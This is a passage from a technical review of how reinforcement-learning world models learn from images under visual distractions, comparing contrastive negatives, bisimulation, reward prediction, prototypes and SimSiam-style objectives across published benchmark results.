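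In 2026, Gulati and Nemenman published the first test to compare the two kinds of negative on a known hidden state while varying how long the distraction lasted. They tested the contrastive model that lost the moving dot, with its architecture unchanged, and DySIB, which learns from real video of a swinging rigid pendulum. DySIB encodes two successive frames into a few numbers and predicts the code of the next two frames, without being given actions.

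Both models normally take their negatives from the same time step of other sequences. Gulati and Nemenman compared these with negatives from all the other time steps of the same sequence. They kept the rest of the loss the same, then froze the trained encoders and used probes to recover the dot's position or the pendulum's angle.

They controlled the distraction by adding noise to every pixel. Each frame's noise mixes the previous frame's noise with fresh noise, and the *correlation time* $\tau$ sets how long a pattern lasts. The noise in frames $k$ steps apart has correlation $e^{-k/\tau}$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the noise is almost entirely new in every frame, and when $\tau$ is infinite, it stays the same throughout the sequence.

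When the noise changed at every frame, across-episode and within-episode negatives both worked. When the noise was fixed, across-episode negatives failed on both datasets, and the error rose towards that of random guessing as the noise got stronger. With within-episode negatives, the error stayed close to that of a network trained on the true positions or angles, at every noise strength tested.

Plotting the codes from a two-dimensional version of DySIB shows the effect of the choice of negatives. Without noise, the codes form a ring, and the position on the ring follows the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring remains if the negatives come from the same video, but breaks into separate clusters, one for each video, if they come from other videos.

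#### When the noise lasts about as long as the episode

Within-episode negatives did worst when the noise lasted about as long as the 17-frame dot sequences. At $\tau = 17$, the correlation between the noise in successive frames is 0.94, so the model can predict the noise well from one frame to the next. The correlation drops to 0.39 over 16 steps, so the noise also differs enough to separate distant frames. A state that tracks the noise can therefore pick out the right frame.

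When $\tau$ is very small or very large, the noise can't help with both predicting later frames and telling the candidates apart. At $\tau = 1$, the noise in successive frames has a correlation of only 0.37, which makes it hard to predict. At $\tau = 1000$, the correlation is still 0.98 between frames 16 steps apart, so the noise is nearly the same in every candidate.

The peak in the error was barely visible unless the noise strength exceeded 2, although the dot is already hard to see at 1.5. With across-episode negatives there was no peak, and the error kept rising as the noise lasted longer.

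Longer sequences also helped only the within-episode version. At a noise strength of 3, Gulati and Nemenman varied the length of the dot sequences and the correlation time together. With across-episode negatives, the worst error stayed near random guessing at every length. With within-episode negatives, the gap between the worst error and the supervised network's error shrank roughly as a power of the length. The error still peaked where the noise lasted as long as the sequence, but the peak got lower. Gulati and Nemenman suggest that a longer sequence gives the encoder more examples for learning features other than persistence, but they have no theory for the power law.

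#### How far these results go

The reported errors are best cases. For the dot, each point is the lowest error among 50 random settings of the learning rate, temperature, batch size and normalization. For the pendulum, each run's error is its lowest test error during training. Selecting results this way requires the true position or angle, which someone training a robot from images would not have. The five best dot settings gave similar results, so the gap between the two kinds of negative does not depend on one lucky run.

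The method also depends on how much the pendulum moves within a sequence. If it hardly moves, the frames are nearly identical, and comparing them teaches the encoder little, however long the video is. When a sequence covers more than one swing, some negatives show the same physical state as the positive, and the loss pushes their codes apart. Gulati and Nemenman therefore say that sequences of periodic motion should cover no more than one period.

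Negatives drawn from the same episode can train the model to encode a moving background in the control tasks, because walking and running repeat the same poses. If a sequence contains three strides, a state that records only the exact pose can't distinguish the three frames that share it, which leaves a loss of ln 3, or 1.1 nats. If a video is playing behind the robot, also recording the video would remove that loss. CoRe did well on the walker and cheetah with these negatives, so the effect can't have been severe there.

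### Conditional mutual information

Let $X$ be a frame, $X^+$ a later frame from the same episode, and $C$ the *context*, meaning everything that stays constant during the episode. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) considers negatives that all have the same context as the positive. With these negatives, InfoNCE is a lower bound on $I(X; X^+ \mid C)$, the information that the two frames share beyond the context.

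The chain rule splits the information that $X^+$ shares with $X$ and $C$ together in two ways:

$$I(X^+; X) + I(X^+; C \mid X) = I(X^+; C) + I(X^+; X \mid C).$$

If a single frame reveals the whole context, knowing $X$ leaves nothing more to learn from $C$, and the second term on the left is zero. So

$$I(X; X^+ \mid C) = I(X; X^+) - I(X^+; C).$$

Across-episode negatives measure the first term on the right if they are drawn independently from all the data. The second term is the part of the first that the context supplies. If the context is one of 200 equally likely still backgrounds, it adds 5.3 nats to each term. The second term is subtracted from the first, so encoding the background does not increase the difference.

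Within-episode negatives remove the reward for storing information that stays constant throughout an episode, but they don't penalize it. In principle, a model with enough capacity could still store the reacher's target without increasing the loss. In practice, this may have a slight disadvantage, because some versions of the loss scale every code to length 1. A constant component uses up part of that length, which leaves less room for codes from the same episode to differ.

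Gulati and Nemenman describe their negatives from the same time step of other episodes as giving a bound on the shared information conditional on the time step, and their negatives from the same episode as giving a bound conditional on the episode. To estimate the unconditional shared information, a model would have to draw negatives across both episodes and times. CVRL and CoRe do roughly that, although frames from the same sequence appear in their batches more often than they would if the draws were independent.

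#### Mazes

Ziarko and colleagues tested the idea on puzzles, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to targets in a maze. They wanted a representation in which the distance between two positions reflects the number of moves between them, so that it could guide a search program. Each puzzle has a different layout of walls, which never move.

With negatives from other puzzles, the model almost immediately learned to pick out the positive with nearly 100% accuracy by recognizing the walls. Its representations formed a tight cluster for each maze, and the distances within a cluster had little to do with the number of moves between states.

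CRTR doesn't require the context to be specified. It samples more than one pair of positions from each recorded game in the batch, so some negatives come from the same game as the positive. Two pairs per game worked well in every setting tested. Accuracy at picking the positive fell, as expected when some candidates are harder to rule out, but the distances followed the number of moves much more closely and the search solved more puzzles.

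The change also helped on the Rubik's Cube, where nothing stays constant for a whole game. With the same search budget, the program solved 63% of cubes instead of 54%. A few moves leave much of a cube as it was, and Ziarko and colleagues think the unchanged part acts as a temporary context. They also found better temporal ordering on recordings of a simulated robot hand. These results come from planning with known rules or from recorded data, so they support the account of what a model learns from the loss but don't test an agent that trains inside its own world model.

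### How many negatives, and how hard

A larger batch raises the maximum value of the InfoNCE bound, but it doesn't necessarily make the task harder. Each negative contributes gradient in proportion to the probability the model gives it. If the state already records a still background, the 50 frames from the right sequence in CVRL's batch might have an exponent of 10 and the other 2,450 an exponent of 0. Those 2,450 negatives would together get about 0.2% of the probability, so nearly all the training signal would come from the 49 negatives in the same sequence.

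*Hard negatives* are negatives that the model has difficulty ruling out. Which ones are hard changes during training. Once the model recognizes the background, frames with other backgrounds become easy to rule out, and the hard negatives are then frames from the same episode. This is probably why even a small share of same-episode negatives has a large effect. In CRTR, each batch has 512 pairs, two from each game, so only one of the 511 negatives for a given position comes from the same game.

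Experiments by Biza and colleagues also suggest that the number of negatives matters less than their kind. On their new Pong data, using 4,096 negatives per positive instead of one did not improve the score by more than the variation between 20 seeds. A smaller batch and a search over learning rates raised the score from 51% to 77%. They used a hinge loss, which ignores any negative beyond the margin, so the result may not apply to InfoNCE.

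CoRe's test suggests the same for InfoNCE, since 32 candidates from one sequence did as well as 1,024 on most tasks. The reacher was an exception, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a larger batch could help there because only other sequences contain frames with the target in a different place.

Within-episode negatives also take less computation when the batch contains more sequences than time steps. With 256 sequences of 17 frames, Gulati and Nemenman needed 15 times fewer comparisons than with across-episode negatives, and a training run took about 120 seconds instead of 200.

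### What each choice removes, and the price

| Negatives | What no longer helps the model | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Other episodes, any time | Only what is the same in all episodes | A still background or an immovable object can be enough to solve the task |
| Other episodes, same time step | The time since the start | The same, and no gain if episodes start at random points |
| Same episode, other times | Anything constant during the episode, such as a still background or the lighting | Goals and walls can go too, and the motion has to be varied without repeating |
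| A mixture of same-episode negatives and negatives from any time in other episodes | Neither the background nor the motion is enough alone | The state needs room for both, and someone has to choose the proportions |

The mixture of negatives is the safest default when nobody knows which of the features that stay constant within an episode matter, and in the grid experiments it preserved both still and moving objects. But it also encourages the model to encode every such feature, including the background. The background and the reacher's target are both constant within an episode and differ between episodes, so the model needs another signal, such as the reward, to drop the background and keep the target.

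A video playing behind the robot is a harder case. Its frames differ between and within episodes, so as long as the model can predict the video, it can use the video to tell the candidates apart, whichever of these choices is made.

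## Comparisons with objectives that need no negatives

In the reacher task, the reward depends on the target and not on a still background, so several groups have built the reward into the objective and dropped the negatives. Others kept an image loss but trained it without negatives. A few of these groups also trained a contrastive agent under the same conditions, and it usually did worse than their own agent.

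### Grouping states by the rewards they lead to

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to next states that are themselves bisimilar. An agent can treat bisimilar states as one without earning less reward. Frames with the robot in the same pose in front of different videos show bisimilar states, but frames that differ in the position of the reacher's target usually don't.

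Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this idea into a training loss. Their agent, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), encodes pairs of observations and makes the distance between two codes match the difference in what follows from them:

$$J=\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\Big)^2.$$

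Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two codes, $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards, and $\gamma = 0.99$ is the discount factor. A transition model predicts a Gaussian distribution $\hat P$ for each next code. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. For Gaussians of equal spread, it is the distance between their means. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.4 and the predicted next codes are 0.3 apart, the loss pushes the two codes towards a distance of |0.9 − 0.4| + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.80.

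For two frames that differ only in the background, the rewards are equal and the loss pulls the codes together, whereas a contrastive loss with negatives from other episodes would push them apart. But the pull can be weak. Suppose one number in the code records a still background and puts the two codes a distance of 1 apart. The transition model then predicts next codes that are also 1 apart, so the target distance is 0.99, only 1% shorter. Over many updates the gap still shrinks to zero if nothing else in training pushes the codes apart.

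Zhang and colleagues also show that if an encoder merges states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the optimal value changes by at most $2\varepsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$, where $c$ is the weight of the future in the distance. When $\gamma$ and $c$ are both 0.99, this bound is 20,000$\varepsilon$. Rewards between 0 and 1 give a discounted return of at most 100, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005, which is 0.5% of the largest possible distance.

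The DBC experiments covered nine control tasks with ten seeds, using plain backgrounds, bouncing coloured circles and Kinetics video. Two baselines shared DBC's architecture but replaced the bisimulation loss, one with reconstruction and the other with contrastive predictive coding. DBC clearly beat both with video backgrounds. On plain backgrounds, SLAC, which learns a latent model by reconstruction, generally did best.

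The contrastive baseline also did badly on a driving task with realistic images, where a car with five cameras has to drive as far as possible along a highway without crashing. After 100,000 steps, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC without any representation loss. This result is based on only three seeds.

Bisimulation does better than contrastive learning in these comparisons, but it also uses extra information, because its loss includes the reward and the contrastive loss does not. TPC and CoRe, the contrastive world models that did well with video backgrounds, also learned to predict the reward.

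DBC has done poorly when tested by other groups, including the TPC and CoRe teams. In the November 2026 tests by Freed and colleagues, which changed the background, camera and colours at once, it averaged 68 over six tasks, compared with 270 for SAC with random crops. They used only four training videos, so variety of footage can't fully explain the low score. Freed and colleagues blame an approximation in the loss, which compares predicted next states by Euclidean distance instead of bisimulation distance.

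### How far reward and transition prediction go alone

It may not be necessary to match distances at all. In their baseline, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, added two prediction losses to SAC and nothing else:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(z_{t+1} - \hat P(z_t, a_t)\big)^2 + \big(r_t - \hat R(\hat P(z_t, a_t))\big)^2.$$

The baseline trains one network to predict the next latent code from the present code and the action, and another to predict the reward from that predicted code. It uses no decoder, negatives, image augmentation or distance matching. Tomar and colleagues trained it on six control tasks with Kinetics driving videos in the background, using five seeds per agent. Its returns were only slightly lower than on plain backgrounds. It beat DBC's published scores, although those came from a different codebase.

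Removing the reward predictor made the representation collapse. A constant code makes the next code trivial to predict, and the error signal from SAC's value network was too noisy early in training to prevent the collapse. Removing the transition loss lowered performance only slightly, with the largest drop on the pole-swinging task.

Tomar and colleagues then used the same set-up to test contrast in two ways:

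- They removed the reward predictor and made the transition loss contrastive. This prevented collapse, but the agent did much worse than the full baseline.
- They kept the reward predictor and replaced the squared error of the transition loss with InfoNCE. This also lowered the returns.

Negatives and the reward predictor therefore both prevent collapse, but the reward predictor also helps the encoder find the part of the image that matters. With the reward predictor in place, negatives gave no further benefit on these tasks.

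This depends on frequent rewards. If the agent gets no reward for a long time, a constant code predicts the reward perfectly and the representation can collapse again. Tomar and colleagues expect this on sparse-reward tasks such as cup-catch. They also found that a linear reward predictor did much worse than a small neural network, probably because it pushed the code to keep little besides the reward. A walking robot's reward may depend on one speed, but choosing its actions requires every joint angle.

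Tomar and colleagues' results for random crops are also relevant to the contrastive agents, since CURL, Dreaming and CoRe all rely on them. Cropping removes mostly background when the robot is in the middle of the picture. When Tomar and colleagues moved the robot off-centre and then zoomed out, the normalized score of SAC with random crops fell from 0.34 to 0.30 and then to 0.23. The test covered two tasks and the first score has an uncertainty of 0.14, so only the direction of the drop, which they call drastic, is credible.

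The baseline succeeded without contrast, whereas a variant of CVRL without an image loss averaged 202, against 727 with contrast. That variant also predicted rewards and next states, since it kept the KL term. A difference in how the policies were trained could explain the gap. Tomar and colleagues trained their policy on real transitions and used the transition model only to shape the encoder. When they trained a recurrent version over several steps, longer horizons lowered the returns on all six tasks. An agent that learns inside its own model needs accurate predictions over many steps, so it could need more than this baseline provides.

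### An adversary in place of the decoder

Freed and colleagues tested the idea in a Dreamer-style agent, VIBES, which learns its policy from 15-step imagined rollouts. At each step, its objective is

$$\ln\frac{\hat p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_\psi(s_t\mid \text{all earlier images, states and actions})}+\ln\hat p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The numerator is the usual transition model, which predicts the next state from the present one. The denominator is a second predictor, the *adversary*, which is given every earlier image. If the adversary predicts better, the state must lack information that helps predict the next state, and the objective penalizes the encoder. With an ideal adversary, the average of the first term is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the state is as informative as the full history.

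Suppose a ball passes behind the robot and the state drops its position while it is hidden. When the ball reappears, the adversary can predict its position from earlier frames and the transition model can't, so the encoder learns to remember the ball. But if the state never records a background video, no future state contains it, and the adversary gains no advantage from access to the video. A state that records the whole video can also reduce that advantage to zero. The objective therefore favors neither storing nor omitting a predictable background, whereas a future-frame contrastive loss rewards the model for storing it.

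Freed and colleagues say their theorems don't imply that the model discards distractors. They attribute the discarding to a bottleneck. The state's random part has 50 numbers, the encoder scales its mean to length 1, and each number has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. But this bottleneck is fairly wide. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives it a capacity of up to 133 nats, and identifying one of the 88 indoor scenes in their robot-arm tests takes 4.5. The model may discard the scene more because it has no incentive to store it than because it lacks room.

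Whatever the cause, the state largely ignores the background. On the cube-lifting task, only 8% of a frame's nearest neighbours shared its background, compared with 41% for DreamerV3. On the reacher, neighbouring states had different backgrounds but similar arrangements of arm and target, sometimes rotated about the centre. Rotation doesn't change which actions are best, so the encoder had grouped equivalent states that differ even in the simulator's own coordinates.

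#### Results on the Distracting Control Suite

VIBES averaged 701 after 500,000 steps on six tasks at the suite's easy setting, where the camera, colours and background all change. A variant of it trained by reconstruction averaged 417. CoRe, the strongest contrastive agent in the comparison, averaged 586, but Freed and colleagues took that figure from CoRe's paper and did not rerun the agent.

Much of the difference between VIBES and CoRe comes from the reacher task, where VIBES scored 930 and CoRe 340. The arm's actions don't move the target, and Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the actions influence. VIBES has to represent the target because the reward depends on it. But CoRe also predicts rewards, so the reward loss can't be the full explanation. CoRe was clearly better on walker-walk, scoring 744 to VIBES's 574.

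Removing the adversary leaves only reward prediction and next-state prediction, much like the baseline that Tomar and colleagues used. This variant averaged 606, slightly more than CoRe. The difference is too small to mean much, but the result shows that a Dreamer-style agent can learn under distraction without a decoder, negatives or image augmentation.

The reward weight may help explain why this result differs from CVRL's poor reward-only result. VIBES weights its reward loss 100 times as heavily as its transition loss, and TPC and DreamerPro also found heavy reward weights necessary with video backgrounds. Scaling the mean to length 1 also rules out shrinking all the codes, a shortcut that TPC had to guard against.

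The adversary raised the average return on all six tasks, but the gain was statistically significant on only two, cup-catch and cheetah-run. Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to matter most when the images hide part of the state. In the robot-arm tests, removing it made little difference on cube-lifting but cut the return on a faucet-turning task from 757 to 365, because two of the six seeds never learned the task.

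### Prototypes instead of negatives

Deng and colleagues kept Dreamer's reward and KL terms and replaced the decoder with a clustering task. Their agent, DreamerPro, has 2,500 *prototypes*, trainable vectors that serve as cluster centres. A training step works as follows:

1. Shift each image sequence at random in two different ways, using the same shift for every frame of a sequence.
2. Encode each frame with a *momentum encoder*, a slowly updated average of the main encoder, and compare the result with all the prototypes.
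3. Adjust the assignments so that the batch spreads evenly over the prototypes. The result is a target for each frame.
4. Train the main encoder to predict a frame's target from the other shifted copy, and train the RSSM state to predict the target of its own frame.

The third step prevents collapse, because an even spread is impossible if every frame has the same code. It also has some of the effect of negatives. A batch contains 50 sequences of 50 frames, and there are as many prototypes as frames, so the loss indirectly pushes frames apart. Although no frame serves as an explicit negative, what the model learns about one frame still depends on the others in the batch.

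Both prediction losses were necessary. Without the loss that uses the RSSM state, the method treated each image separately and ignored motion. Removing the loss that uses the shifted copy made the targets uninformative and gave the encoder too little training signal.

Deng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a contrastive world model (TPC) and one without negatives (DreamerPro), because they rebuilt TPC on the same code base as DreamerPro and used the same reward weight. With Kinetics backgrounds, DreamerPro had the higher return on five of six tasks, with the largest gaps on walker-run (394 against 161) and reacher-easy (641 against 462). The two were nearly equal on cup-catch, and TPC had the higher return on cheetah-run (444 against 349).

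On plain backgrounds DreamerPro averaged 857, Dreamer 774 and TPC 625. A model can therefore drop the decoder without losing performance on clean tasks, although TPC and Dreaming did lose some. DreamerPro did slightly better than Dreamer on the two running tasks. Dreaming had done badly on those tasks, and its states lacked the floor pattern.

Three seeds is a small sample for such comparisons. DreamerPro's score of 811 on finger-spin averages two seeds above 950 and one near 500. The 2021 preprint reports large gains over Dreamer on the clean tasks, but the abstract of the published 2022 version describes their performance as similar.

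TPC and DreamerPro also differ in more than their use of negatives. TPC predicts future codes, while DreamerPro's state predicts the cluster of a frame it has already received as input, so the objective that performed better here is a current-frame one. DreamerPro also trains on shifted copies of the images, which TPC's objective does not use. That difference could matter, because random crops alone raised Dreaming's score on reacher-hard from 11 to 868.

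### Matching two views of one frame

*MInCo*, published in 2025, also drops the clustering. Its image loss is SimSiam, a method from computer vision. The encoder receives two shifted copies of a frame, and a small network predicts the code of one copy from the code of the other. The gradient flows only through the predicting side, which in practice keeps the codes from collapsing even though the loss doesn't push the codes of different frames apart.

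The loss applies to the encoder's output, so it does not train the RSSM directly. Both copies show the same background, so an encoder could satisfy the loss whether or not it records the background. MInCo relies on two other losses to make the state useful for control, one that predicts the reward and one that predicts the action from two successive frames. Inverse dynamics was also the method that found the moving dot in front of fixed noise.

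According to *MInCo*, earlier world models suffer from an "information conflict" because the image loss increases the information that the state shares with the new image, while the KL term reduces it. In an ideal model this opposition is useful, because the model benefits only from storing information that helps prediction.

As evidence of a conflict between the two terms, the paper measures how often their encoder gradients point the same way on walker-walk. The gradients agreed more than half the time for MInCo and less than half the time for four reconstruction-based models. The measurement covers only one task, and agreement between gradients is not a goal in itself.

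MInCo starts with a KL weight between 0.00001 and 0.0001 and, on most tasks, raises it tenfold every 12,500 steps up to a limit, so the encoder learns to represent images before the transition model constrains it much. In ablations, even the best constant weight found gave much lower returns. Removing SimSiam also hurt performance, while removing the action loss mattered only on the harder tasks. Adding the rising KL weight to an ordinary Dreamer improved performance as well.

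MInCo averaged 850 over six tasks on plain backgrounds and 819 with natural video behind the robot, while Dreamer fell from 809 to 255. RePo, which has no image loss and limits how much information the state takes from each image, reached 694 with video. Adding SimSiam to RePo improved it, so an image loss can still help an agent that already predicts rewards and next states.

The text reports that MInCo did slightly better with video backgrounds than without them on walker-walk and hopper-stand. The table shows the same for walker-walk, but on hopper-stand the return falls from 884 without video to 854 with it.

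Decoders trained on MInCo's frozen states reconstructed the robot but not the background video. They also omitted the floor pattern on plain backgrounds, yet MInCo scored 825 on the clean cheetah task, against Dreamer's 746. This weakens the idea that Dreaming did so badly on that task because it lost the floor. A state that accurately captures the cheetah's motion may contain enough information about its speed.

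*MInCo* shows that a world model can do well with video backgrounds without negatives, but it doesn't test a contrastive agent, so it can't show that removing negatives helped. It suggests that negatives might hurt because an untrained cheetah can stay stuck in one pose for several steps, and a contrastive loss then treats nearly identical frames as different.

### Why one agent without negatives failed

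By contrast, in *Contrastive World Models*, the agent that predicted future features without negatives failed almost completely when balls or videos appeared behind the robot, even though it had matched the other agents on plain backgrounds.

The momentum encoder that supplied the targets is an unlikely cause, since DreamerPro uses one too, but it also spreads its targets evenly over the prototypes, which rules out a constant code. MInCo differs in more ways, because it matches two copies of the same frame, predicts actions, and raises the KL weight during training. Future features include the motion of the background, and a model without negatives can lower its loss either by predicting that motion or by making the features less varied. Matching two copies of one frame doesn't involve predicting the background.

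The rising KL weight is the best supported of MInCo's distinctive features, but the evidence for it comes only from MInCo. Neither paper tests a component of one agent in the other, and the failed agent may also have needed a heavier reward weight. Its failure is evidence against that design, but DreamerPro, MInCo and VIBES show that objectives without negatives do not always fail.

### Redrawing only part of the image

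A decoder can also help if it redraws only the parts of the image that matter for the task, as Kim and colleagues showed with masks from the simulator. Tomar and colleagues found much the same when they added decoders to a model-free agent. Their best reconstruction variant redrew the robot on a black background, while redrawing the full image made the baseline worse.

Partial reconstruction was enough for good performance on cup-catch, where rewards are too sparse to guide the encoder on their own, but it still failed on reacher-easy. The simulator provided both the masks and the black background, and a real robot has no such source.

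Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) tries to learn the division instead. It keeps one state for the task and another for distractors, reconstructs the image from both, and gives the policy only the task state. Freed and colleagues object that this assumes the two parts evolve independently. The arm's shadow in CVRL's box-pushing task would break that assumption, because it moves with the arm. On the faucet-turning task, TIA scored 47 against 757 for VIBES. On cube-lifting it scored 274 against 562, but with only three seeds and a very wide spread.

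StarWM, the 2026 model whose toy world showed that DreamerV3 tends to store useless positions, also keeps a decoder and directs it at the relevant regions. The difficulty for this family of methods is now identifying the background rather than ignoring it.

### The scores side by side

The table gives mean returns over the six tasks in each test with distractions. It omits DBC's original results and those of Tomar and colleagues because they appear mainly as learning curves or normalized scores.

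| Test | Agent | How it learns from images | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics driving video, 1 million steps, 3 seeds | Dreamer | Reconstruction | 62 |
| Same | TPC | Future-frame contrast | 453 |
| Same | DreamerPro | Prototypes | 562 |
| Distracting Control Suite (easy), four DAVIS training clips, 500,000 steps, 5 seeds | DBC | Bisimulation distances | 68 |
| Same | DreamerV3 | Reconstruction | 277 |
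| Same | VIBES with a decoder | Reconstruction | 417 |
| Same | HRSSM | Masking and bisimulation | 599 |
| Same | VIBES without the adversary | Reward and next state only | 606 |
| Same | VIBES | Adversary, reward and next state | 701 |
| Same suite and steps, 10 seeds, copied from CoRe's paper | CURL | Contrast between two crops | 391 |
| Same | CoRe | Future-frame contrast | 586 |
| Natural video, tests from *MInCo* | Dreamer | Reconstruction | 255 |
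| Same | RePo | No image loss | 694 |
| Same | MInCo | Two views of one frame | 819 |

Only rows from the same test are directly comparable. The score of 819 does not show that MInCo outperforms VIBES, because the footage differs and the two tests share only three of their six tasks (walker-walk, cheetah-run and cartpole-swingup). The two rows copied from CoRe's paper are only partly comparable. They come from the same suite at the same setting, but from another code base, and CoRe trained with random crops while VIBES used no augmentation.

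Cheetah-run appears in all three tests and shows how much the conditions matter. Versions of Dreamer scored 30 on it in the DreamerPro paper, 100 in *MInCo* and 309 in the tests by Freed and colleagues. The last figure is for DreamerV3, a newer agent, so part of the increase may come from the agent rather than the footage. Dreamer's scores span a range almost three times as large as the gap between TPC and DreamerPro on the same task.
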